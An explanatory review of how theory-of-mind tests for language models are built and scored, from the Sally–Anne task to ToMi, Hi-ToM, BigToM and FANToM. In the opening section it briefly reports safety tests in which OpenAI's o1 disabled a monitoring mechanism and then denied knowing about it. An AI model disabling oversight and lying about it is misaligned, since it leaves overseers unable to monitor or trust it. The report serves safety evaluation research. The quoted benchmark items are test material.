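# Theory-of-mind tests for language models: asking for the final state or tracking beliefs step by step

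## What is theory of mind, and how is it tested with stories?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, intentions and other mental states to oneself and to other people, and so to predict what they will do. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper that asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists then tested for it in children, and from 2017 computer scientists gave versions of the children's tests to programs that answer questions about text. Interest now centers on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

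The usual test is a short story in which a character misses a change, followed by a question about what that character now believes or will do. Psychologists call this a false-belief task. The belief has to be false so that answering from the facts alone gives the wrong answer. If the belief were true, anyone who knew the facts could answer correctly without thinking about the character's mind.

Developers want to measure theory of mind because their systems deal with people, who often don't say what they know or mean. Safety evaluators also want to measure it because deceiving someone on purpose takes some grasp of what that person believes. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) cite tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. In some of those tests, OpenAI's o1 model disabled a monitoring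 mechanism and later denied knowing about it. Aoshima and Akiyama argue that measuring theory of mind would help evaluators work out whether such behaviour is a learned pattern of words or something closer to intent. They concede that a model that does well on stories about other people may not do as well with the person it is talking to.

### The Sally–Anne task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first widely used false-belief task in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a green box. Maxi comes back wanting it, and the child hearing the story has to say where he will look.

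Two years later Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted the task so that they could give it to autistic children. They acted it out with two dolls, Sally and Anne, and first checked that the child knew which doll was which. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne takes the marble out and puts it in her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks three questions:

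- Where will Sally look for her marble? (the belief question; the answer is the basket)
- Where is the marble really? (the reality question; the box)
- Where was the marble in the beginning? (the memory question; the basket)

Of 27 typically developing children, 23 answered the belief question correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome but only 4 of 20 autistic children. Baron-Cohen and colleagues had predicted this kind of gap because they hypothesized that autistic children lack a theory of mind, though in later studies a fair number of autistic participants passed. Typically developing children tend to start passing at about four years old. Younger children tend to answer "the box", where they know the marble is. *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* (Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 178 studies and more than 4,000 children in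 which this age pattern held across countries and many changes to the procedure.

The reality and memory questions are control questions, needed because a child can easily answer the belief question correctly without considering Sally's point of view. For example, a child who looks away while Anne moves the marble will think it is still in the basket and answer "the basket". The reality question reveals that the child missed the move. The memory question mainly checks whether a wrong answer about Sally might reflect only poor memory, since a child who has forgotten where the marble started cannot work out where Sally left it.

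With two containers, a child who guesses at random gets the belief question right half the time, but gets all three questions right only one time in eight. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, say the purpose of the control questions is to protect against chance. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, go further and hold that a correct answer about a false belief means something only if the test-taker also gets the reality question right for the same story.

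### Beliefs about beliefs

Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about another person's belief. Perner and Wimmer introduced the standard test for it in 1985, with a story about an ice-cream van.

John and Mary are in the park, where the ice-cream man tells them he will stay all afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then changes his mind and tells John that he is driving to the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too. John does not know that they met. Where does John think Mary will go for ice cream?

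The answer is the park. John and Mary both know the van is at the church, so the only false belief in the story is John's belief about what Mary believes. A child who answers with the van's real location will say "the church", and so will a child who works out only what Mary believes. The experimenters again asked control questions, such as whether Mary knows that the van is at the church.

Children generally pass this test at around six or seven, two or three years after they pass Sally–Anne. Psychologists disagree about the reason for the delay. Some think children first have to acquire a new concept, that one mental state can be about another. Others think children already have the concept but struggle because the ice-cream story is long and hard to follow.

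*A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism* (Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan, 1994) tested the second view with a shorter story. A mother has hidden a puppy for her son Peter's birthday and, to keep the surprise, tells him he is getting a toy. Peter finds the puppy without her knowing. His grandmother then asks the mother on the phone what Peter thinks he is getting, and the participant has to give the mother's answer ("a toy"). One control question, "Does Mom know that Peter saw the puppy?", checked only whether the participant could handle a sentence with one person's knowledge nested inside another's.

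In an earlier study with the ice-cream story, none of 10 autistic participants passed, although all of them could do a first-order task. With the shorter stories, 7 of 12 autistic participants answered the second-order belief question correctly both times, as did 8 of 12 participants with intellectual disabilities. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups were small and the two studies tested different people. But it shows why wrong answers need to be interpreted as carefully as right ones, since a person or a machine can fail a theory-of-mind story by losing track of its events.

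### From dolls to text

The exercises that connect these experiments to language models had nothing to do with beliefs. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) published bAbI, a set of 20 small tasks for testing whether a program can reason about what it reads. In the simplest task, Mary goes to the bathroom, John moves to the hallway, Mary travels to the office, and the question is "Where is Mary?" A program that finds the word "Mary" and returns the nearest place might say "bathroom", but it has to use her latest move to get the correct answer, "office".

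Most bAbI answers are a single word, so they are easy to mark right or wrong. The researchers generated the stories by computer from a small simulated world, which also supplied the correct answers. Some tasks require the program to combine facts. If John is in the playground and picks up the football, the program must work out that the football is in the playground. One task asked why John went to the kitchen, and the answer could be that he was hungry. The characters therefore had inner states of a sort, but they had no beliefs that could differ from the facts.

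In *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) rewrote the Sally–Anne test in the bAbI style: Sally puts the milk in the pantry and leaves the kitchen, Anne moves it to the fridge, and Sally comes back. The program is then asked, "Where did Sally search for the milk?" The text never mentions what Sally believes, so the program has to infer her belief from her earlier action and use it to work out where she searched. For training, Grant and colleagues also wrote stories that stated the belief outright ("Sally believes the milk is in the pantry") and stories that ended with a question about the belief instead of the search.

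They tested a memory network, a type of neural network that stores the sentences of a story and gives most weight to the ones that best match the question. The network could already solve most of bAbI, but it did badly on the new stories. Its median accuracy was about 55%, even after training on examples of exactly the same form as the test, half with true beliefs and half with false ones. After training on stories that stated the belief, it passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief test, which should have been easier. Grant and colleagues' explanation is that the network had learned to look for a sentence containing both "Sally" and the name of a container. When Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the milk, that sentence gives the milk's old location.

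Grant and colleagues then gave the network a separate memory for each character, containing only the sentences that character could observe. Trained on the full mixture of stories, this version scored almost perfectly on both tests, a big improvement. However, the researchers had marked in advance who could observe each sentence. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a reader normally has to infer this from the story. That inference is arguably a large part of the Sally–Anne task.

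Each story in this first dataset had one scored question, and none of the questions went beyond first-order belief. The following year, Nematzadeh and colleagues, who included all three of the 2017 researchers, added second-order questions and brought back the psychologists' reality and memory questions.

### The final state and the steps before it

All of these questions ask for what this report will call a relational state: who or what stands in which relation to what. "Where is the milk?" asks for a plain relation between two things. "Where does Sally think the milk is?" asks for a nested one, because it relates Sally to a further relational state, which may or may not be true. A second-order question adds another layer. Written out:

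- in(milk, pantry)
- thinks(Sally, in(milk, fridge))
- thinks(Anne, thinks(Sally, in(milk, fridge)))

Nesting makes a question harder but does not change which moment it is about. "Where is the milk?" and "Where does Sally think the milk is?" are both normally about the state after the last event in the story, and a test that scores only these answers uses final-state questions. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) calls this "endpoint question answering" and describes it as the usual way to test theory of mind in language models. The memory question is a partial exception because it is about the start of the story, but it covers where the object was, not what anyone believed.

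In one of Nematzadeh and colleagues' stories, Anne and Sally are both in the kitchen at the start. The containers are transparent, so anyone who walks in can see where the milk is.

| Event | Who sees it | Where the milk is | Where Sally thinks it is | Where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The milk is in the fridge | Both | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Sally leaves | Both | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
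| Anne moves the milk to the pantry | Anne | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |
| Anne leaves | Anne | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |
| Sally comes back | Sally | Pantry | Pantry | Fridge |

State tracking means keeping the third column correct as events unfold. Belief tracking means keeping the last two columns correct, which requires a separate record for each character. It also depends on the second column, because a character's belief changes only when that character learns something.

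Final-state questions test the bottom row. A model that ignores Sally's absence and assumes she always knows where the milk is would still answer correctly at the end that she will look in the pantry. But it would have been wrong about her for two events in the middle of the story, when she still thought the milk was in the fridge. The first-order question cannot reveal this mistake because Sally no longer has a false belief when it is asked, though the second-order question probably would.

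An intermediate probe is a question or task that tests one of the earlier steps. For example, did Sally see Anne move the milk? Where did Sally think the milk was just after Anne moved it? The most thorough set of probes would ask what each character saw and believed after every event, which for this story means filling in the whole table. The table has fifteen entries for the milk's location, and asking about every entry in the bottom row would cover three of them.

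A model can also get some beliefs right and others wrong at the same moment in a story. Bawatneh and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. The model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but when it has to write out everyone's beliefs, it gets Bob's belief about Alice wrong. Bob missed the move, so he should assume that Alice also still thinks the ball is in the box.

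## How are the stories, questions and correct answers produced?

A theory-of-mind dataset has hundreds or thousands of questions, and each one needs a correct answer. In most of the well-known datasets, a program writes each story as a list of events and works out the answers from the same list. In others, language models or people write the stories, which read more naturally, but the answers depend more on someone's judgement.

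### Stories from a grammar

Nematzadeh and colleagues generated their 2018 stories with a grammar, a set of rules for which words can fill which slots in a sentence. The grammar contains entities (people and things) and predicates (actions such as "enter" and "move", and mental terms such as "think"). Each entity has properties that determine its role. For example, Sally can move an apple because she has the property of being an agent, which the apple lacks.

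The grammar produces three types of story. In all of them Anne and Sally enter the kitchen and the milk is in the fridge. They continue as follows:

- **True belief:** Anne moves the milk to the pantry while Sally is there.
- **False belief:** Sally exits, and then Anne moves the milk to the pantry.
- **Second-order false belief:** Sally exits, Anne moves the milk to the pantry and exits too, and Sally comes back. Sally now knows where the milk is, but Anne doesn't know that she knows.

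There are also four types of question: the memory and reality questions from the Sally–Anne task, a first-order question ("Where will Sally look for the milk?") and a second-order question ("Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk?"). This gives 12 answers:

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
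| Reality | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| First-order | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| Second-order | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

The two belief questions have different answers only in the last column. In the other two story types, a model that ignores Anne and outputs the place where Sally will look also gets the second-order question right.

Nematzadeh and colleagues released the stories in two versions. In the easier version, each story stands alone. In the harder one, the program joins stories together, so a test question follows four separate episodes, most of them irrelevant to it.

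### The rule behind the answers

The second-order false-belief story has seven events. The previous section followed Sally's belief and Anne's belief about it. With Anne's own belief added, the full record is:

| Event | Where the milk is | Where Anne thinks it is | Where Sally thinks it is | Where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anne enters the kitchen | – | – | – | – |
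| 2. Sally enters the kitchen | – | – | – | – |
| 3. The milk is in the fridge | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| 4. Sally exits | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| 5. Anne moves the milk to the pantry | Pantry | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |
| 6. Anne exits | Pantry | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |
| 7. Sally enters | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry | Fridge |

One rule fills in all the belief columns. If a character is in the room, their belief takes the current state of the world, and otherwise it stays as it was. A second-order belief changes only when both characters are in the room. Write w(t) for the milk's location after event t and P(t) for the set of people in the room. Then for any two characters A and B:

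- belief of A at t = w(t) if A is in P(t); otherwise A's belief at t − 1
- A's belief about B's belief at t = w(t) if A and B are both in P(t); otherwise the same belief at t − 1

At event 7, only Sally is in the kitchen. She now believes the milk is in the pantry, but Anne still thinks Sally believes it is in the fridge, where it was when the two were last together.

The rule extends to beliefs about beliefs, nested to any depth. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that keeps a separate record for every chain of characters, such as "what Bob thinks Alice thinks". After each event, it updates only the records for chains in which every character witnessed the event.

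A generator that works this way has the correct value for every cell of the table. The 2018 test has a question about one cell per story. These programs therefore already contain the answers to many intermediate probes, but the tests mostly don't use them.

The answers also depend on conventions that a reader may not share, such as transparent containers. Nematzadeh and colleagues made the containers transparent to keep the story types alike, because a sentence such as "Sally looks inside the pantry" would have given away which type a story was. But the example stories never say that the containers are transparent, and most fridges are opaque. If the containers were opaque, Sally would learn nothing by coming back, and the last row would read pantry, pantry, fridge, fridge. The neural networks of 2018 could learn the convention from 10,000 training examples, but a language model given one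 story and no examples has to guess it.

Another convention is that characters learn only from events they are present for, not by inference. Under this convention, the answer to "Where does Sally think Anne thinks the milk is?" would be the fridge. But Sally left Anne alone with the milk and came back to find it moved, so she could reasonably conclude that Anne moved it. The 2018 test doesn't include this question, though later tests include second-order questions in both directions.

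The rule also assumes that anyone in a location sees everything that happens there. This assumption is reasonable for a kitchen, but Sclar and colleagues (2023) point out that if "Anne is in the USA", she does not see everything that happens in the USA.

### Making the stories less predictable

The 2018 stories follow their three templates so strictly that a few word-matching rules are enough to answer every question. For example, a story without the word "exited" must be a true-belief story. Le and colleagues therefore replaced the three templates with a single random generator in their 2019 dataset, ToMi.

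Their program picks a room, an object, two containers and two characters. Each story starts with both characters entering the room, where the object is in the first container. The program then shuffles the remaining events. In the shortest stories, one character moves the object and the other leaves. The order of these two events determines whether the character who leaves has a true or false belief about where the object is. In longer stories, the character who left may return or go to a different room, and the one who moved the object may leave too. The program also inserts up to two movements by a third character and up to two irrelevant remarks, such as "Oliver dislikes the kitchen".

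As the program writes a story, it records what each character believes. It then uses this record to classify the story as true belief, false belief or second-order false belief. If it already has enough stories of that type, it discards the new one and generates another. This method, called rejection sampling, produces equal numbers of each type without a separate template for each.

Le and colleagues ask six questions about every story: a reality question, a memory question, a first-order question about each of the two characters and a second-order question in each direction. Their main score is joint accuracy, the share of stories for which a model answers all six correctly. Every question except the memory question is about the end of the story.

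Random stories are mostly poor tests of theory of mind unless they are selected. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) generated stories at random from ToMi's three kinds of action (entering, leaving and moving an object). With two characters and two moves, 87% of the stories had no belief question whose answer depended on which character it was about. A model could answer every question about such a story by state tracking alone.

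The researchers' own generator, ExploreToM, searches for stories that a particular language model gets wrong. It allows more actions than ToMi. Characters can carry an object to another room, change it (by salting an apple, for example), tell each other about a change or chat about a topic. For each action, the researchers programmed the conditions it requires and its effects on the world and on first- and second-order beliefs.

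Under the simple rule, two people in a room always know about each other. Two of the additions break this symmetry by letting a character secretly watch an event, or be in the room but too distracted to notice it. If Diane secretly sees Beth salt the apple, Diane knows that it is salted and that Beth knows this, but Beth thinks that Diane doesn't know.

The search method is A* ("A star"), a standard algorithm that extends the most promising partial solution first. Here the partial solutions are unfinished stories, and the program gives each one a cost:

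f = g + h

The first term, g, is the share of questions about the story so far that the target model answers correctly. The second, h, estimates how unlikely the finished story is to meet the user's requirements, such as exactly three people and four important actions. It equals 0.1 times the share of 50 random continuations that fail to meet them. Since h can't exceed 0.1, the search depends mostly on the model's mistakes. Each search adds three actions at a time, up to 15, and scores 50 partial stories.

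The search produced slightly harder stories than the simpler approach of generating many stories and keeping the hardest. With the same budget, the model's accuracy was 2 percentage points lower on the search's stories, which were also 1.6 actions shorter on average.

On stories chosen this way, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered only 9% of first-order questions correctly in one setting. But the search had selected those stories because GPT-4o did badly on them, so the score doesn't show how well it would do on ordinary stories.

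### Deeper nesting and characters who lie

ToMi and ExploreToM stop at second-order beliefs, while *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) goes up to fourth order. Each Hi-ToM story has five characters and one to three chapters. In each chapter, the characters enter a room containing an object, then take turns moving it or leaving it alone before they exit. The program keeps a dictionary of nested beliefs and generates five questions per story, one for each order from zero ("Where is the object really?") to four.

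After they leave the room, characters may also make claims about where the object is, in public or in private. He and colleagues designed these claims to be deceptive. This means the answer key needs rules about whom to believe, so every prompt includes four assumptions:

1. Characters witness everything that happens in a room until they leave it.
2. A character can infer another's mental state only if the two have been in the same room or have interacted in public or private.
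3. Characters tend to lie, and what they tell others does not change their own beliefs. Listeners tend to trust a speaker who left the room later than they did, and everyone knows the order in which people left.
4. People talking in private know that others can't hear them, and know that anyone can hear a public claim.

In one story, William, Jack, Charlotte, Noah and Hannah enter a hall with a carrot in a red basket. They leave in that order. The first three don't touch the carrot. Noah moves it to a green envelope before he goes, and Hannah moves it back to the basket. They all meet in a waiting room, where Charlotte publicly claims that the carrot is in the green envelope. Hannah then privately tells Charlotte that it is in a blue container. The question is where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, with 15 containers to choose from.

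William last saw the carrot in the red basket. But Charlotte left after him, so by the third assumption he believes her. Everyone heard her claim and knows who left when, so everyone can work this out. Under the assumptions, the answer is therefore the green envelope. Without them, "red basket" would be at least as sensible, particularly to a reader who has just learned that these people tend to lie.

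Lu, Zhang and colleagues later used the generator to produce 3,000 new questions for *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), but kept only two of the four assumptions in their training prompts.

A question with four "thinks" may also be much simpler than it looks. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched a cake's last move together, what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks about the cake is where they all saw it go. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting the different events that determine the answers at each layer of a question, starting with what Amy thinks, then what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. The paper calls this count the question's effective order. The second-order question in the milk story has an effective order of two, because Anne's own belief comes from moving the milk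 and her belief about Sally's comes from the earlier moment when they both saw it in the fridge.

Most of the published questions have an effective order lower than their nominal order. Of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions, only 3 had an effective order of four, and for 26 a single event determined every layer. Among second-order questions, 36.2% of those in ToMi and 6.6% of the location questions in a released sample of ExploreToM had an effective order of two. A model can answer a question with a low effective order without keeping the layers apart, but the low order doesn't prove that it did so.

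### Errors in the computed answers

Errors in a program that generates answers can make those answers wrong. The same audit by You and colleagues recomputed the answers from the generators' logs of events. On ExploreToM's location questions, the recomputed answers matched the released ones 98.5% of the time. On ToMi's second-order questions, they matched for all 550 labeled "ToM" but only 68.0% of the 1,448 labeled "no-ToM", leaving about 460 disagreements among 1,998 questions.

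A disagreement between two programs doesn't show which is wrong, but Arodi and Cheung had already reported inconsistent labels in ToMi in 2021. Several later groups corrected the second-order answers before using the dataset. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), for example, used a corrected version.

The corrected version also fixes a problem with the stories themselves, which often don't say which room a container is in. In an example from Sclar and colleagues' 2023 paper, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and an object is in the basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. Where does Ethan think it is? ToMi's answer is always the basket. In a small study with 20 people, 80% agreed when the object was a hat and the new container was a box. Only 20% agreed when the object was an apple and the new container was a pantry, presumably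 because a pantry is likely to be in the kitchen, where Ethan now is. The corrected version adds a sentence such as "The basket is in the front yard."

Researchers don't agree on whether ToMi's containers are transparent. The same 2023 paper describes them as opaque and says a character knows the new location only if they were in the room for the move. But ToMi's characters can only enter, leave, move things and express likes and dislikes. If its second-order false-belief stories follow the 2018 pattern, the returning character must be able to see where the object is, because they have no other way to find out.

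Hi-ToM has the clearest errors. Each of its 600 questions appears twice, once in a prompt that asks only for the answer and once in a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. For 138 questions, You and colleagues found that the two copies have different "correct" answers. These conflicts affect 35 of the 120 second-order questions, 48 of the 120 third-order questions and 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, but none of the reality or first-order questions. At least one answer in each conflicting pair must be wrong, although He and colleagues had reviewed the questions and answers by hand. A model that gave the same answer to both copies of each fourth-order question could score at most 77% on those questions.

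### From lists of events to readable stories

Sentences like "Aiden exited the porch" are easy for a program to handle, but they don't read like a natural story. ExploreToM has an optional step called infilling, in which a language model rewrites the events one at a time as ordinary prose. A language model then checks that the recorded beliefs still hold after each rewrite.

Rewriting the event lists as infilled stories makes the answers somewhat less reliable. A human reader agreed with 99% of the answers to 100 questions about the plain event lists, and with 89% of the answers to another 100 questions about infilled stories. The rewriting sometimes introduced ambiguity, and sometimes made a character's mental state more explicit, which made the questions easier. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend the infilled stories only for training models and use the plain lists for testing.

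*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) describes BigToM, whose stories start from a causal template instead of a list of movements. The template has slots for what a character wants, sees, does and believes, and for an event that changes the situation. OpenAI's GPT-4 writes one sentence for each slot. In one story, a barista called Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor's belief about the milk is true if the next sentence says she sees the swap and false if it says she doesn't. The rest of the story stays the same, so a difference in a model's answers must come from that sentence.

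The template supports three kinds of inference. A model may have to use what Noor saw to infer what she believes (forward belief) or what she will do next (forward action). In the hardest kind, backward belief, it has to infer a character's belief from her action. In one example, a pearl diver called Mei spots an oyster that she thinks contains a pearl. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives down to collect the oyster. The story doesn't say whether she saw this happen, but she would be unlikely to dive for an oyster she knew was empty, so the expected answer is that she still thinks it contains a pearl.

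Gandhi and colleagues made 25 versions of each of 200 templates, 5,000 items in all. Only some versions state the character's original belief. Control versions replace the important event with an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play.

The answers here depend on GPT-4 having written sentences that fit the template and on readers finding the same inference natural, because no tracker guarantees them. Two of the researchers checked 100 templates. One judged that 92% followed the intended structure, and the other 96%. In a later check for *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), 510 outside readers answered questions from the six main conditions. Average agreement was 94% for forward-belief questions with a false belief, but only 69% for forward-action questions with a false belief and 68% for backward-belief questions with a true one. Items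 with less than 90% agreement often had incoherent stories or debatable answer options, and the researchers who ran this check dropped all of them from their experiments.

*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers much more than beliefs about where things are. It uses eight types of task from psychology, including false-belief stories, hints, white lies and faux pas (remarks that offend someone by accident), and 31 of the abilities on a psychologists' list of theory-of-mind abilities. After training from psychologists, the researchers wrote 2,860 multiple-choice questions based on everyday situations, rather than copying existing test items that models may have seen in training. In one, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him, but Mike feels guilty. The question is why, and one of the options is that his brother has been working without a break to pay for the lessons.

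No update rule could answer that. Chen and colleagues, who wrote the test, had a second member of the team answer every question and discussed disagreements, with a third member where necessary, until they agreed on 99.4% of the answers. When 20 graduate students took the test without any discussion, their answers matched the key about 85% of the time. Some of the gap is surely human error, but some may come from questions with more than one defensible answer.

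## What can a correct answer about the final state show?

A correct answer is good evidence of theory of mind only if nothing simpler would have produced it. One way to check is to see how well a program does without the information the test should require. Le and colleagues did this for the 2018 stories. They reasoned that if theory of mind means reasoning about another agent, passing a test of it should require some information about that agent. Their program used no such information and answered every question correctly.

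### Rules that ignore the characters

The program, Algorithm 1, identifies the type of question from a single word and then answers from the order of words in the story:

| Word in the question | Type of question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "beginning" | Memory | The object's first location in the text |
| "really" | Reality | The object's last location in the text |
| "look" | First-order | Its last location before the last "exited" |
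| "think" | Second-order | Its last location before the first "exited" |

If nobody exits after the sentence that says where the object is, both belief rules return the last location in the text.

The milk stories from the previous section show how this works:

1. Anne entered the kitchen.
2. Sally entered the kitchen.
3. The milk is in the fridge.
4. Sally exited the kitchen.
5. Anne moved the milk to the pantry.
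6. Anne exited the kitchen.
7. Sally entered the kitchen.

The first five lines are the false-belief story. The word "exited" appears only in line 4, and the last location given for the milk before that is the fridge, so both belief rules return "fridge". Both answers are correct, because Sally missed the move and Anne knows that Sally missed it.

All seven lines together are the second-order false-belief story, and both rules again return correct answers. The last "exited" is now in line 6, so the first-order rule returns "pantry", where Sally can see the milk. The first "exited" is still in line 4, so the second-order rule returns "fridge", where Anne thinks Sally will look.

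If we add only line 6, "Anne exited the kitchen", to the false-belief story, Sally is still outside and still thinks the milk is in the fridge. But the last "exited" now refers to Anne, so the first-order rule returns "pantry".

| Story ends after | Where Sally will look | The rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Line 5 | Fridge | Fridge |
| Line 6 | Fridge | **Pantry** |
| Line 7 | Pantry | Pantry |

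The rule's answer changes when Anne leaves at line 6, but Sally's belief doesn't change until she comes back at line 7. No story from the 2018 templates stops at line 6, so this mistake never lowers the rule's score.

Neural networks also did well on the 2018 stories. Le and colleagues trained three kinds, and all scored 100% on the easier version and between 90.7% and 94.9% on the harder one. In 2018, Nematzadeh and colleagues had reported much worse results for such networks. The two groups corresponded but found no clear reason for the difference. On the harder version, the memory network got 98.6% of first-order questions right but only 71.9% of memory questions, because the object's first location was sometimes too far back for the network to store.

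Because the rules also get a perfect score, a high score on these stories gives no reason to prefer theory of mind as the explanation. This doesn't prove that the networks learned the same rules.

### Scoring a whole story at once

ToMi shuffles the events, so its stories can stop at points like line 6. Its main score, joint accuracy, also exposes a trade-off that one question per story could hide, where a model gets better at Sally's belief while getting worse at saying where the milk really is. Le and colleagues define it as:

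AccJ(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ_{s ∈ S} Π_{q ∈ Q(s)} 1(â_q = a_q)

Here S is the set of stories, Q(s) is the set of questions about story s, a_q is the correct answer to question q, and â_q is the model's answer. The term 1(â_q = a_q) equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, so a single wrong answer makes the product for that story zero. A model that answers all six questions correctly on one story and five of six on another has an average accuracy of 92% and a joint accuracy of 50%.

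The table below shows the results on ToMi. The last column is the average accuracy raised to the sixth power, which is roughly the joint accuracy to expect if errors on different questions were independent.

| | Average | Joint | Joint if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (Algorithm 1) | 77.5% | 36.5% | 22% |
| Memory network (MemNN) | 77.2% | 44.3% | 21% |
| Relation network (RelNet) | 86.0% | 57.4% | 40% |
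| Recurrent entity network (EntNet) | 90.6% | 66.8% | 55% |

The trained memory network had no higher average accuracy than rules that ignore the characters. Their joint accuracy differs a little, but the rules still pass more than a third of the stories.

Every joint score is also well above what it would be if errors were independent. EntNet, which explicitly keeps a record of the state of the world, averaged about 0.56 mistakes per story, but all of them fell in a third of the stories, which had about 1.7 each. This is what one would expect if some stories are easy throughout and others are hard in several places.

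The networks did much worse on stories with false beliefs. On first-order questions, RelNet scored 96.4% when the character's belief was true and 10.4% when it was false. The memory network fell from 85.5% to 12.6%, and EntNet from 94.3% to 55.0%. Random guessing between the object's two locations would have got about half of the false-belief questions right, so RelNet was not guessing. It was presumably giving the object's real location, since it answered every reality question correctly.

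A network that fails almost every false-belief question can still average 86%, mostly because there were few such questions. The memory network scored 85.5% on first-order questions about true beliefs, 12.6% on those about false beliefs, and 70.7% overall, so only about a fifth of the first-order questions can have involved a false belief. Joint accuracy has the same weakness, since most of the stories that RelNet passed must have been ones in which neither character was wrong about where the object was. For this network, separate scores for true-belief and false-belief questions are more informative than either the average or joint accuracy.

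Joint accuracy also magnifies errors in the answer key, because one wrong answer in the key makes a perfect respondent fail the whole story. ToMi's roughly 460 disputed second-order answers are spread over 999 stories. If those answers are wrong, as You and colleagues claim, a respondent who tracked every belief correctly would fail between 230 and 460 stories, for a joint accuracy of 54–77%. A network trained on the same key could learn its errors, unlike a language model that sees no examples.

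Le and colleagues made modest claims for their test, ToMi. They thought a longer set of rules could probably solve it, but that these rules would have to use information about the characters, which is an improvement on the 2018 test. They called success on ToMi a prerequisite for a full theory of mind.

### Several questions about one fact

The six ToMi questions are about different things: where the object is, where it was, and what two people believe. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, instead asked about a single fact in several ways. Their benchmark, FANToM, has 256 conversations that a language model wrote, in which people come and go while the others keep talking. In one, Kailey steps out for a coffee, and while she is away the others learn that Linda's dog is a golden retriever. The test then has six types of question:

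- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (free answer)
- The same question with two options: she believes it is a golden retriever, or she doesn't know.
- Which characters know the correct answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?" (list)
- Does David know the correct answer? (yes or no, repeated for each character)
- Given that Linda has a golden retriever, which characters know this? (list)
- Does Sally know this? (yes or no, repeated for each character)

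All six depend on who was there when the breed came up. In this example the right answer about Kailey is that she doesn't know, so the question tests whether the model can recognise ignorance. Sally, by contrast, has a definite but false belief.

Kim and colleagues followed two criteria from the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti. The first is that the character's mental state must differ from the test-taker's. The test meets this criterion because the model reads the whole conversation, including what the character missed while absent. The second is that no simpler process should explain a correct answer, so the researchers wrote wrong answers that share more words with the conversation than the right answers do. A model that only matched words, which was enough to solve the 2018 test, would therefore tend to choose the wrong answer.

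The "All" score counts a fact only if the model correctly answers every question about it except the free-answer one. (A stricter version, "All*", includes that question.) In 2023, most models scored below 1%. The table shows the best results, which come from tests on short excerpts of the conversations. The column before "All" is the product of the three scores to its left.

| | Belief, two options | Who can answer (list) | Who knows this (list) | Product of the three | "All" |
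|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 73.3% | 37.8% | 36.4% | 10% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 80.6% | 51.1% | 63.6% | 26% | 26.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on FANToM | 93.4% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 55% | 53.7% |
| People | 93.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 77% | 87.5% |

Chain of thought here means prompting GPT-4 to think step by step before answering. Flan-T5-XL is a much smaller model from Google. The researchers trained it on some conversation topics and tested it on others, where it matched people on the two-option question but not on "All".

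Kim and colleagues call it "illusory" theory of mind when a model answers one question correctly but fails another that needs the same reasoning. If GPT-4 had tracked that Kailey missed the news about the dog, it should be able to leave her off the list of people who know the breed.

The product column partly supports this reading. People's "All" score is well above the product of their separate scores because their eight mistakes all fell in the same four of the 32 question sets they answered, as if someone who misread a conversation then got several questions about it wrong. The models' "All" scores are close to the product, as we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, though, because their "All" score also required correct yes-or-no answers. The researchers didn't ask people those questions because they considered them redundant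 after the lists.

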